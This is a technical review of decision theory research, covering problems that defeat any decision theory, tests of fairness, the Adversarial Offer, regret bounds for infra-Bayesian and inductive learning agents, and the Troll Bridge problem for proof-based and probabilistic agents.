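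### Problems that defeat any given theory

*On Functional Decision Theory* describes someone who punishes agents for following FDT. This makes FDT look bad, but any decision theory would look bad if its followers were punished, so the example is no evidence against FDT in particular.

A forum contributor known as drnickbone found a way to defeat a decision theory without checking whether the agent follows it. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a simple version, in which X can be any decision theory. An agent may take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. As the agent knows, the person who prepared the boxes first worked out what X recommends in this problem. She then put $2,000 in the opaque box if X forbids taking it, and left it empty if X allows taking it.

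| What X allows | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | An agent with a better rule gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

If X allows either box, its followers can do as well as anyone by taking the transparent one, but X doesn't require that choice. Adding the requirement creates a new theory, and somebody can then prepare the boxes against it.

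Randomising doesn't help either. In another of drnickbone's problems, a predictor simulates followers of X facing ten boxes and puts $1,000,000 in the box they are least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. Followers of X can't have more than a 10% chance of winning, which they get by choosing uniformly at random. That produces a ten-way tie, so the money goes in box 1. Anyone with a different theory who can work this out takes box 1 and wins.

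Benja Fallenstein proved a general result of this kind for agents that choose by searching for proofs. For each decision theory that such an agent might follow, there is an "evil" problem that gives the second-best outcome to agents who do what the theory would do in that problem, and the best outcome to agents who do something else. A theorem about self-referring sentences guarantees that such a problem exists, even though its definition depends on what the theory does when it faces the problem.

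More encouragingly, Fallenstein also proved that for every problem that provably gives the same outcome to agents who act the same way, some version of UDT does as well as any agent could. This version searches for proofs in PA plus true axioms that state the outcome of each action. An evil problem therefore exploits an agent's ignorance of a mathematical fact. But an agent with extra axioms is a new agent, and it has an evil problem of its own.

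This is compatible with Lewis's proof, which concerns a single set of beliefs. Suppose someone prepares Skalse's boxes against EDT by working out what it advises an agent who knows that she follows EDT. For her, taking the opaque box would be evidence that EDT allows it and that the box is empty, so she takes the transparent one. EDT therefore forbids the opaque box, which contains $2,000. Someone who knows that he follows a different rule gets no such evidence and can take the $2,000, but his beliefs differ from hers.

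### What makes a problem fair

These results show that every decision theory is sometimes beaten by another, unless there is some reason to exclude the problems used. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, argues that critics of the idea of "fair problems" would never scrutinise any other way of making decisions so harshly. That may be true, but defenders still need to say which problems are fair.

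Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Fallenstein's more exact version requires that any two agents who act alike get the same outcome. Skalse's boxes pass this test. As Skalse points out, whoever prepares them doesn't need to know which theory the agent follows, and the agent could win by choosing differently. Joyce's reply doesn't apply, because everybody faces the same boxes with the same contents. Preparing the boxes requires computing what X recommends, which must be possible if people can use X at all, but it doesn't require predicting a person.

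Skalse also considers a stricter test, under which two agents face the same problem only if they assign the same probability to every proposition. Agents who know which theories they follow will usually fail this test, so a defender of X could use it to dismiss the comparison. But it would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. If a CDT agent and an EDT agent can each foresee their own choice, they can infer what is in the opaque box, so their beliefs differ and one-boxers could no longer argue that their theory is better because it makes them richer.

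One could also say that X gives the right advice even though followers of other theories earn more. X's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box, and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But the person who takes the $2,000 doesn't seem to be making a mistake either. What is rational would then depend on which theory someone already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems after all.

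The tests give different results for the main cases. The table assumes that agents know which rule they follow and that predictors are equally accurate about everyone who makes the same choice.

| Test | Newcomb's problem | Adversarial Offer | Skalse's boxes | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who act alike get the same outcome, or the same odds | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Everyone faces the same situation | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
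| Everyone has the same beliefs | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Troll Bridge passes the first test because the payoffs in the original version don't depend on why the agent crosses, even though the troll supposedly punishes agents who cross for a dumb reason. The bridge blows up exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so if PA is consistent, an agent who crosses out of habit gets the full +10.

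Demski's version for agents that weigh probabilities fails the first test because the outcome depends on the agent's reasons. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because it gave crossing a probability of zero and then applied its chicken rule. This is easy to fix for an agent that gives zero probability to exactly the statements PA can refute. Such an agent applies its chicken rule to crossing only if PA is inconsistent, so the original troll would treat it the same way.

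### Losing money one could have kept

Oesterheld and Conitzer cite and accept Skalse's argument, but they object to CDT because the buyer voluntarily takes a loss. This objection compares the buyer's own options with each other, so it doesn't depend on whether another agent would have faced the same boxes or held the same beliefs.

In a modified version of Skalse's boxes, the environment can make either an EDT or a CDT agent earn less than somebody else, but only the CDT agent loses money. Two boxes cost $1 each, and the buyer may take one or decline. Theory X now includes a rule for breaking ties, so it always recommends exactly one choice, and each box contains $3 unless X recommends buying it. At most one box can therefore be empty. If X is EDT, a follower who knows this expects any box she buys to be empty, so she declines and loses nothing. Both boxes are then full, and a follower of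 some other theory can make $2. If X is CDT, the buyer treats the contents as fixed. He knows that at most one box is empty, so he must think that at least one of them is at least 50% likely to be full, and so buying looks profitable. He buys the box that X recommends, finds it empty and loses $1.

This way of judging theories doesn't automatically favour EDT. In XOR Blackmail, an EDT agent pays $1,000 even though refusing wouldn't have given her termites.

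Some causal theorists might reply that CDT isn't meant for such situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine such a theorist comparing their cases to testing a car underwater. They answer that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. And if CDT isn't meant for agents that others can predict, we still need a theory for those agents, which include many computer programs.

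### Whether the agent is right about the bridge

Defenders of the proof-based agent can say that it is right, without claiming that Troll Bridge is unfair. One commenter under *Troll Bridge* imagines an agent that jumps off a roof if and only if it can prove, falsely, that jumping is wise. If it jumps, we learn that its reasoning was already broken. Similarly, the bridge agent could be right about what its crossing would indicate, without supposing that crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

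Another commenter says that the agent "is reasoning correctly about the kind of agent it is". Its source code does imply that it would cross only if PA were inconsistent. An agent built to act only when it is certain that its logic is consistent will never act, because it can't get that certainty. It isn't making a mistake, and a designer who wants different behaviour should give it a different logic.

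The same commenter thinks the agent could even say that it controls whether PA is consistent. If you used PA and saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent, and you can't rule out seeing this because you can't prove that PA is consistent. Demski replies that this confuses the consistency of the world with the consistency of PA. PA proves that no statement is both true and false, so an agent that relies on PA is certain that the ball won't do both. But the agent can't prove that nobody will ever derive a contradiction from PA's axioms.

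Demski objects to the circular reasoning behind the agent's certainty and to the poor results it leads to. He doesn't find it absurd in itself that an agent might control whether PA is consistent.

People also dispute what counts as a dumb reason. Demski says the critic should choose a standard that suits the theory being tested, and that the theory's own supporters should agree the reasoning looks bad. For example, someone who thinks agents should rely on PA's proofs will presumably agree that something has gone wrong if PA proves a contradiction.

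A commenter proposes a more general troll that blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. A version of the Troll Bridge argument then seems to work against almost any agent, however it evaluates its options. Demski answers that this begs the question. Such a troll punishes any agent whose expectations differ from what it can prove, and the dispute is about whether the two should always agree.

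Demski blames the environment in one case, where an agent learns by trial and error, without reasoning about proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge unless the agent has a record of safe crossings. No agent can ever build up such a record. Demski sees nothing wrong with an agent that learns to stay away, any more than with someone who avoids fire after getting burned every time. In the original Troll Bridge, by contrast, the proof-based agent has never had a bad crossing, and the bridge is safe to cross.

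Demski has met supporters of proof-based decision theory who think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe that it controls PA's consistency. They conclude that its reasoning isn't bad and that the problem is unfair. He agrees that this is the crux, and says his verdict on proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on it. His point about choosing a suitable standard doesn't resolve it, because supporters can agree that a contradiction in PA would be terrible and still think the agent is right to infer one from its crossing.

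### Whether anyone could set up these problems

Causal theorists can also argue that the most troublesome environments couldn't exist. Neal believes someone could stage an ordinary Newcomb problem today by sorting people into categories, but he argued in August 2026 that nobody could stage Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance that way. The bet on the prediction works as intended only if the participant thinks the prediction is more than 75% likely to be right, even after he takes his own deliberations into account.

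Suppose the participant follows CDT and compares whole plans. Taking one box and betting against the prediction pays $75 whatever the predictor predicted. Taking both boxes and betting against the prediction pays $175 if she predicted one box and loses $25 if she predicted two. If he leans towards taking both, he becomes more confident that she predicted this, so taking one looks better, but if he then leans towards taking one, taking both looks better.

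Neal imagines a display that shows the participant's current choice and a button that changes it. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but the participant can't tell exactly when his choice will become final. He keeps pressing the button. The two plans look equally good only when he thinks the predictor was equally likely to have foreseen either choice, and each press moves him back towards that belief. The display ends up showing each choice about half the time, so the final choice is effectively random.

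Let p be his probability that she foresaw one box, and q his probability that he will take one box. If she can't predict how his wavering will end, then:

Probability that she is right = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When p is ½, this equals ½ whatever q is, which contradicts the requirement that it exceed 75%. Putting less than $50 in the transparent box doesn't remove the contradiction. To do better, the predictor would have to know exactly when the participant will press the button, which might depend on a passing thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that she would need to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail. He also thinks that a rule against randomising would in effect forbid using CDT, because following CDT makes the participant waver.

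If she does simulate him, he can't tell whether he is the original or the copy. If both versions take one box and back the prediction, he gets nearly $125 and has no reason to switch. CDT and EDT agree on this plan. But Neal doubts that a simulation could stay accurate through so much wavering.

Neal leaves open whether this argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. It seems to help a human buyer who wavers between the two boxes, because he profits on average if the seller can't tell which box he will settle on. But the seller needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, so he has to be almost completely unpredictable. In Neal's example, the choice is random largely because the deadline is hidden. A buyer who only has to name a box must randomize on his own, which most people fail to do when they play rock-paper-scissors.

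A deterministic program can't waver unpredictably if the seller has its code. A causal theorist could insist that such a program isn't really following CDT, but Oesterheld and Conitzer find that unsatisfactory. Nor does it help to suppose that the buyer might be the seller's copy. Assume he thinks that he is equally likely to be the original or the copy, and that the copy cares about what the original earns. Neal's method then gives these average payoffs:

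| | Other version declines | Other version buys box 1 | Other version buys box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | $0 | +$1 | +$1 |
| Buy box 1 | +$1 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$1 | +$2 | −$1 |

If he expects the other version to decline, buying a box looks better. If he expects it to buy box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he expects it to buy box 2, box 1 looks better. So he can't settle on any choice, whereas in Newcomb's problem the same uncertainty gives him a reason to take one box. In fact, the program and its copy always make the same choice, so the program loses $1 if it buys a box and nothing if it declines.

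### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could settle part of this question by teaching people CDT, offering them the boxes, letting them deliberate for as long as they like, and seeing whether a seller with data on earlier buyers can predict their choices better than chance. If she can't, the Adversarial Offer threatens mainly agents whose code or thoughts others can copy. If she can, blaming the environment doesn't help a causal theorist much, because sellers would have a reason to create such an environment.

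No experiment of this kind could settle the dispute over Troll Bridge, because both sides accept the proof. They disagree about whether an agent deciding what to do should treat crossing as evidence that PA is inconsistent. Resolving this would require a convincing account of what would happen if an agent did something that, by its own logic, it should not do.

Every decision theory has an evil problem, so the existence of such problems doesn't favour one theory over another. In practice, a designer has to decide which environments an agent is likely to meet, or which ones it must be able to survive, before asking how well its decision rule performs.

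## The view that agents need guarantees against every environment in a class

A designer can choose a class of environments and try to prove that an agent will do well in all of them. Some researchers consider this a better test than any single puzzle, because an agent might get Newcomb's problem right by luck, or get it wrong and still be the best choice for the class as a whole. The proofs are mostly about learning agents, which face a type of problem many times and can correct themselves. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has developed much of this approach with Alexander Appel.

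### Regret

The usual measure of failure is regret, which is the average amount the best policy would have earned minus the average amount the agent earned. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7, but the player doesn't know which is which. Always using the better machine would earn $70 on average over 100 rounds. A player who tries each machine ten times, then settles on the better one, earns 10 × $0.30 + 90 × $0.70 = $66, so her regret is $4. A player who keeps alternating between them earns $50, so his regret is $20. After 1,000 rounds, her regret is still $4 and his is $200.

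Researchers look for an upper bound on regret that holds in every environment in the class and grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If regret grows like √T, a hundred times as many rounds produce only ten times as much regret, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the average does not shrink.

When there is a predictor, an agent's regret depends on what its earnings are compared with. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes one box with probability p. One-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing pays p/4 more. An agent who always takes one box earns 3/4, but two boxes would have paid 1 given the same prediction, so it has a regret of 1/4 compared with the best action. An agent who always takes both boxes earns only 1/4 but has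 no regret. If whole policies are compared instead, the one-boxer has no regret and the two-boxer has a regret of 1/2.

### Reinforcement learning with predictors

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They give the example of a self-driving car that tests careful and aggressive driving on random days. Careful driving looks better as long as other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut the cars off more often, and careful trips take longer than they did during the test.

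In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probabilities but not the outcome of each random choice. Always taking one box earns 10 per round, and always taking both earns 5. But for any fixed probabilities, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so a learner that keeps trying both options comes to prefer two boxes. As it takes both boxes more often, the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The learner's estimated earnings from both options fall, but the estimate for two-boxing stays 5 higher, and the learner ends up earning 5 per round instead of 10. If the predictor could foresee each choice with some fixed accuracy, the learner would earn more in rounds where it took one box, and it could discover this.

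Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner tries every action infinitely often and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, much as in Schwarz's version of CDT. This means that every action the learner still takes must be among the best given the policy itself. A learner that stops experimenting can get stuck on one-boxing, because it no longer checks what taking both boxes would pay.

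A ratifiable policy always exists if the payoffs change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In the story about Death in Aleppo or Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. One common type of learner takes whichever action looks best, except in random trials that become rarer over time. It never mixes the two cities evenly, so it can't settle on any policy. Another type, whose probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, can sometimes learn to mix. When meeting Death in Aleppo paid 5 instead of 0, this learner reliably learned to go there two thirds of the time, provided its randomness faded slowly enough.

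Bell and colleagues show that even smooth learners can fail. They construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They prove that learners of this type almost surely never settle there. In another test, learners played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the learner does, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. The learners kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles, though that this continues forever is still a conjecture. The paper suggests that a learner could avoid these problems by estimating the value of whole policies, but it doesn't test this.

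### Hypotheses that leave some things open

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of possible environments, gives each a probability and revises these as it learns. Its usual guarantees assume that the true environment is on the list. That assumption is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world, because the agent would need a complete model of something larger than itself. The podcast AXRP (2021) presented Kosoy and Appel's theory, infra-Bayesianism, as a response to this problem and to environments that can simulate the agent's future choices.

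An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some parts of the environment and leave others open. For each action a, it gives a set M(a) of probability distributions over what might happen, and the agent judges the action by the worst of them:

Value of a = the lowest expected reward under any distribution in M(a)

The agent then chooses the action with the highest value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process resets both probabilities every round. The first machine guarantees an average of 0.3 and the second 0.4, so the agent always uses the second. It doesn't switch even if the first keeps paying more, because an adversary could be trying to lure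 it there.

The paper compares this agent with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme case, and some of them choose the first machine. Such agents are easy to outperform, and the paper acknowledges that a Bayesian who considered all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also use the second machine.

Infra-Bayesian agents can give ordinary probabilities to different hypotheses and assume the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves open. They also learn from observations in their own way, because simply updating every distribution could make them abandon a good plan.

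Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins $1 if it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and can still win $1 by guessing the colour. Planning to guess black gives a 2/3 chance of winning whatever the proportions are, while planning to guess red might give only 1/3, so the agent plans to guess black. But once it learns that the ball isn't yellow, black might have no chance, while red has at least a 1/3 chance. An agent that simply updates every distribution therefore changes its guess to red.

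An infra-Bayesian agent also counts the reward it would have expected under each distribution in the case it has now ruled out. If there are no black balls, the chance of yellow was 2/3, so the plan to guess black still scores 2/3. The plan to guess red scores only 1/3 in its worst case, so the agent guesses black. Like a UDT agent, it sticks to the plan it would have chosen beforehand.

### Newcomb's problem

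*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and possibly $10 in the opaque one. The agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor, whose accuracy is α, forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average payoff is then:

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

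This increases with p when α is greater than 0.55, the same threshold that Neal's formula gives for these prizes. In simulations, the agent consistently chose the best policy both above and below this threshold. But the researchers told it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had no unknowns to learn about or guard against. It succeeds because it evaluates policies, as a UDT agent would, not because it prepares for the worst.

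Infra-Bayesians can also model a perfect predictor with the Nirvana trick. The agent treats the forecast as unknown but imagines an infinite reward whenever the forecast is wrong. The worst case for either choice is then a correct forecast, which pays $10 for taking one box and $1 for taking two, so the agent takes one box. The infinite reward only makes the agent ignore impossible cases, which a designer could also have excluded directly, so the trick does little to explain why one-boxing is right.

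The trick can fail if both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor adds the $10 only if the agent would take one box after seeing the money. If the agent sees an empty box, it never shows what it would have done with a full one, so the forecast can't turn out to be wrong. The worst case is then an empty box whatever the agent plans, so the agent has no reason to plan on one-boxing. A small random chance that the predictor fills the box anyway solves this, because the agent's response to a full box might then always be tested.

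### The 2025 regret bounds

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves limits on regret for agents that learn which of these partial hypotheses are true. The environment can change its behaviour every round and respond to what the agent has done, as long as it does only what some hypothesis in the agent's class allows. Regret is the difference between the best average reward that a true hypothesis guarantees and what the agent earns.

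By this definition, an agent whose only hypothesis is the pair of ranges can stay with the second slot machine and have no regret for missing a higher payoff on the first. But if it also considers the hypothesis that the first machine always pays at least 0.6 on average, and that hypothesis is true, it must learn to use that machine. The definition is lenient because agents often couldn't meet a stricter one. In some of these environments, regret compared with the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

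One of their results concerns tasks that consist of separate episodes. If there are S possible situations, A actions, H steps in an episode and T episodes, regret grows at most like:

H × √(S³ × A × T)

This ignores constants and slower-growing factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so it allowed about 22 times as much regret over a hundred times as many episodes, while the new bound allows ten times as much. The proof assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that rewards within an episode are suitably limited and that each episode starts afresh. Appel and Kosoy also improve a bound for a class of problems with a simpler mathematical structure.

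The method has to prevent too much optimism as well as inaccurate predictions. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0.8, and a true hypothesis is that it gives at least 0.7. An agent can keep expecting 0.9 without contradicting the hypothesis, but it may then keep choosing this action over a better one. For finite classes, the method sets the agent's predictions through an imaginary betting market, in which one bettor profits whenever the agent expects too much. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether a fast one could achieve regret that grows like √T under the same assumptions.

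The 2026 infra-Bayesian experiments have no similar bound, and the agent's regret in them still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Testing hypotheses that promise a reward

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the comparison with actions the agent didn't take, and they want a standard that an agent with limited computing power can meet. They illustrate the difficulty with a simpler version of the Adversarial Offer. A safe option pays 0.5, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. As in the original offer, whichever option the agent knows it will choose, the other option looks better. An agent that knew everything and always chose the best option would therefore contradict itself.

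Their boundedly rational inductive agents face a series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates can't be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

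In the example, the hypothesis "take the safe option and get 0.5" is always correct, so the agent can estimate less than 0.5 only a finite number of times. Since its estimates can't stay too high, its average reward must be at least 0.5 in the long run. The risky option always gives 0 when the agent takes it, so the agent must take the safe option almost all the time. Each time the agent tests the hypothesis "take the risky option and get 1", it gets 0, which adds a full point to that hypothesis's total shortfall.

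Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its budget. The agent follows the highest bidder, subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's budget and adds the reward received. A hypothesis that predicts too much reward runs out of budget, but a small allowance eventually lets it bid again. The agent needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

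Their main guarantee is that if some option always gives a reward of at least L when the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward is at least L. L can change from round to round, but a fast computation must be able to find both the option and L. In the original Adversarial Offer, declining costs nothing, so the agent's average loss shrinks to zero. The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

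The guarantee doesn't prevent losses in early rounds or stop another agent from earning more. In the simpler offer, as in Skalse's boxes, an agent with a different rule can take the larger prize. When two of these agents play each other, they can settle on almost any outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone. They can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

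### Irreversible mistakes and excessive caution

Learning from a mistake helps an agent only if it can still act on what it learned. Suppose one of two identical doors leads to a room that pays $1 a day forever, and the other leads to a room that pays nothing and that the agent can never leave. An agent that always picks the left door loses $1 a day if the good room is on the right. An agent that tosses a coin loses 50 cents a day on average wherever the good room is. Under any policy, regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments.

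*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) avoids such traps by considering only environments in which the agent can still achieve the best long-run reward after any finite series of actions. If the agent can list the possible environments, some policy achieves the best possible value in all of them. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) points out that without this assumption, a Bayesian agent may fail to learn the best behaviour even if its hypotheses include the true environment, because a single wrong action can cause a permanent loss. Appel and Kosoy's bound for episodes avoids the problem because no mistake lasts beyond the end of an episode. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues try to maximise only the current reward, so they would take a good reward now even if it ruined every later round.

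Caution helps to avoid traps, but it can also be expensive. The 2026 infra-Bayesian experiments used two machines that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better-paying machine also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the risk as unknown, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite probability that the world was risky. These are the results for agents that always took the action they considered best:

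| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian who badly underestimated the danger, but no better than one who judged it correctly. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each use of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to using it 99 times. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how likely disasters are, which the agent was not supposed to need to know.

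A designer can make the guarantee cover more environments by widening the sets of distributions, but this also weakens it. If each slot machine could have any probability of paying out, the worst case for both would be zero, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. If the sets are too narrow, the real environment may fall outside all of them, and the guarantee won't apply.

### Troll Bridge

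Nobody appears to have published a proof that infra-Bayesian agents or boundedly rational inductive agents handle Troll Bridge. Demski and Kosoy discussed the infra-Bayesian case in the comments under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. Demski finds it unclear how to pose the problem for an infra-Bayesian agent, because the troll's argument works on agents that accept whatever their logic proves, and infra-Bayesian agents don't have to. He thinks they may well learn to cross by discarding hypotheses that do badly, but this wouldn't explain how an agent that does respect logic should reason. Kosoy suggested studying the question with a version of the theory that includes logic, but didn't know what the result would be.

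The main guarantee of Oesterheld and colleagues seems to cover a repeated version of the original problem. If PA is consistent, the bridge holds every time, so the hypothesis "cross and get +10" is always correct. With the payoffs rescaled to fit the theory, the agent must eventually cross almost every time, though a troll that blew up the bridge whenever the agent crossed as a test could prevent this. But the agent learns that the bridge is safe by crossing it repeatedly. The guarantee doesn't cover what an agent should expect before its first crossing, when its only evidence is a proof that crossing would end in disaster.

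## Does weighing risks or exploring get an agent across Troll Bridge?

A proof-based agent stays off the bridge because it acts only on what it can prove, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Eisenstat and Demski argue that an agent that works with probabilities stays off too, so the problem isn't limited to agents that demand proof. They also argue that this second agent's refusal is much less justified. It seems better placed to cross, because it could admit some doubt about its own logic and judge the odds to be good.

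### Weighing the odds

In the probabilistic version in *Troll Bridge*, the agent gives every statement a probability, and these probabilities respect logic. Anything that PA proves gets 1 and anything that PA refutes gets 0. For simplicity, assume that nothing else gets 0. The agent then follows three rules:

1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
2. If the probability of not crossing is 0, don't cross.
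3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay put if the two are equal.

Rules 1 and 2 are a version of the chicken rule, for cases where one action has probability zero and so its expected utility is undefined. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of rule 1, so an agent that crossed because crossing had the higher expected utility would be safe. The payoffs are still +10 for a safe crossing, −10 for an explosion and 0 for staying. Bad is again the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

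1. Suppose that PA proves Bad.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. It must have crossed because of rule 1 or rule 3.
4. Since PA proves Bad, the agent is certain of Bad. Under rule 3 it would have compared −10 with 0 and stayed put.
5. So it crossed because of rule 1, and the troll blew up the bridge.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that, given step 1, Bad is true.
7. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if Bad is provable, Bad is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Bad.

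The agent is therefore certain of Bad. If PA is consistent, rules 1 and 2 never apply, so the agent uses rule 3, expects −10 from crossing and does not cross.

The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because step 4 only requires an explosion to be worse than staying. Demski reduces the penalty to −0.000001 and keeps the reward at +10. Anyone weighing those payoffs should cross unless they think an explosion is more than 99.99999% likely, but the agent still refuses. Since the agent stays put in a tie, the proof would work even if the penalty were zero. For an agent that crosses in a tie, Demski has the troll punish those crossings too, and the proof still works.

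A low probability of inconsistency doesn't help an EDT agent cross. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one in a million chance that its logic is inconsistent, and is certain that it would cross only in that case. An EDT agent uses the probability of inconsistency given that it crosses, which is therefore 1. A CDT agent would keep the probability at one in a million, which would give crossing an expected utility of about 9.99998.

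One commenter objected that an agent doesn't need a proof to cross, only a favourable estimate, such as a 99% chance of getting +10. That is true, but step 1 supposes that PA proves Bad, and an agent that accepts PA's proofs can't keep its 99% estimate under that supposition. Demski answered that a proof is still a proof for an uncertain agent. Starting out unsure doesn't help unless the agent can also doubt something it has proved.

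### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Another idea is to make the agent cross occasionally at random, so that it can see for itself that the bridge holds. But the troll is supposed to punish agents that cross for any reason other than crossing being a good idea, and a random crossing fits that description. Demski connects the chicken rule to random exploration through a series of small changes:

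- The agent takes an action if PA proves that it won't.
- The agent takes an action if it gives that action a probability of 0.
- The agent takes an action if it gives that action a probability below some small number ε.
- The agent takes an action at random with probability ε.

For the agent above, the first two rules are equivalent. The third also covers actions the agent almost never takes, since the agent has little experience of them and its expectations about them may be inaccurate. The fourth replaces the agent's probabilities with an outside source of randomness. Exploration has a similar purpose to the chicken rule, because it prevents an agent from judging an action it has never tried.

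Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly, and in a small share of rounds it tosses a coin to decide whether to cross. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the coin or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose also that PA proves Bad for some round, and that the agent crosses in that round. The agent was certain that crossing would yield −10 and staying 0, so its expected payoffs gave it no reason to cross. Either the coin made it cross or PA is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up in both cases. So if Bad is provable, it is true, and Löb's theorem again gives a proof of Bad.

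Once the agent believes this proof, exploration only reinforces its mistake. It crosses only when the coin flip triggers exploration, and each of those crossings ends in an explosion. It never sees the result of a deliberate crossing, which would have been safe.

### A safe record, then a refusal

No real agent could give probability 0 to every statement that PA refutes, because it would have to know every proof in advance. Logical induction, a more realistic method, assigns and revises probabilities for mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The traders are programs, and the method sets prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

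Agents that use logical induction can't observe the results of actions they don't take, as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out, so they still have a reason to explore.

According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent of this kind might cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each round, and then stop for good once it finds the proof. The post omits the argument for this claim, but Demski (2017) had already sketched one in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. He credits the ideas mainly to Eisenstat and says he hasn't checked the sketch in detail.

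In the sketch, the agent gets 5 for staying, 10 for crossing deliberately and 0 for crossing to explore. It chooses a policy using prices from an early stage of the market, and the policy can then use later prices. Suppose that by the early stage there is a proof that the agent gets 0 if it crosses in the current round. In a sufficiently late round, the early prices will reflect this proof, so the chosen policy won't cross. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so it gets 0. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem then implies that it is provable, so the agent refuses to cross. Using an even earlier stage only postpones the refusal, provided that this stage also advances with the rounds.

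In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the market's wealth and badly wants the agent to cross. Demski replied that if the price of a statement jumps to $1 as soon as it is proved, a proof that crossing is bad would wipe this trader out. He expected the same result if prices only rose quickly towards $1, but said this difference might block the argument.

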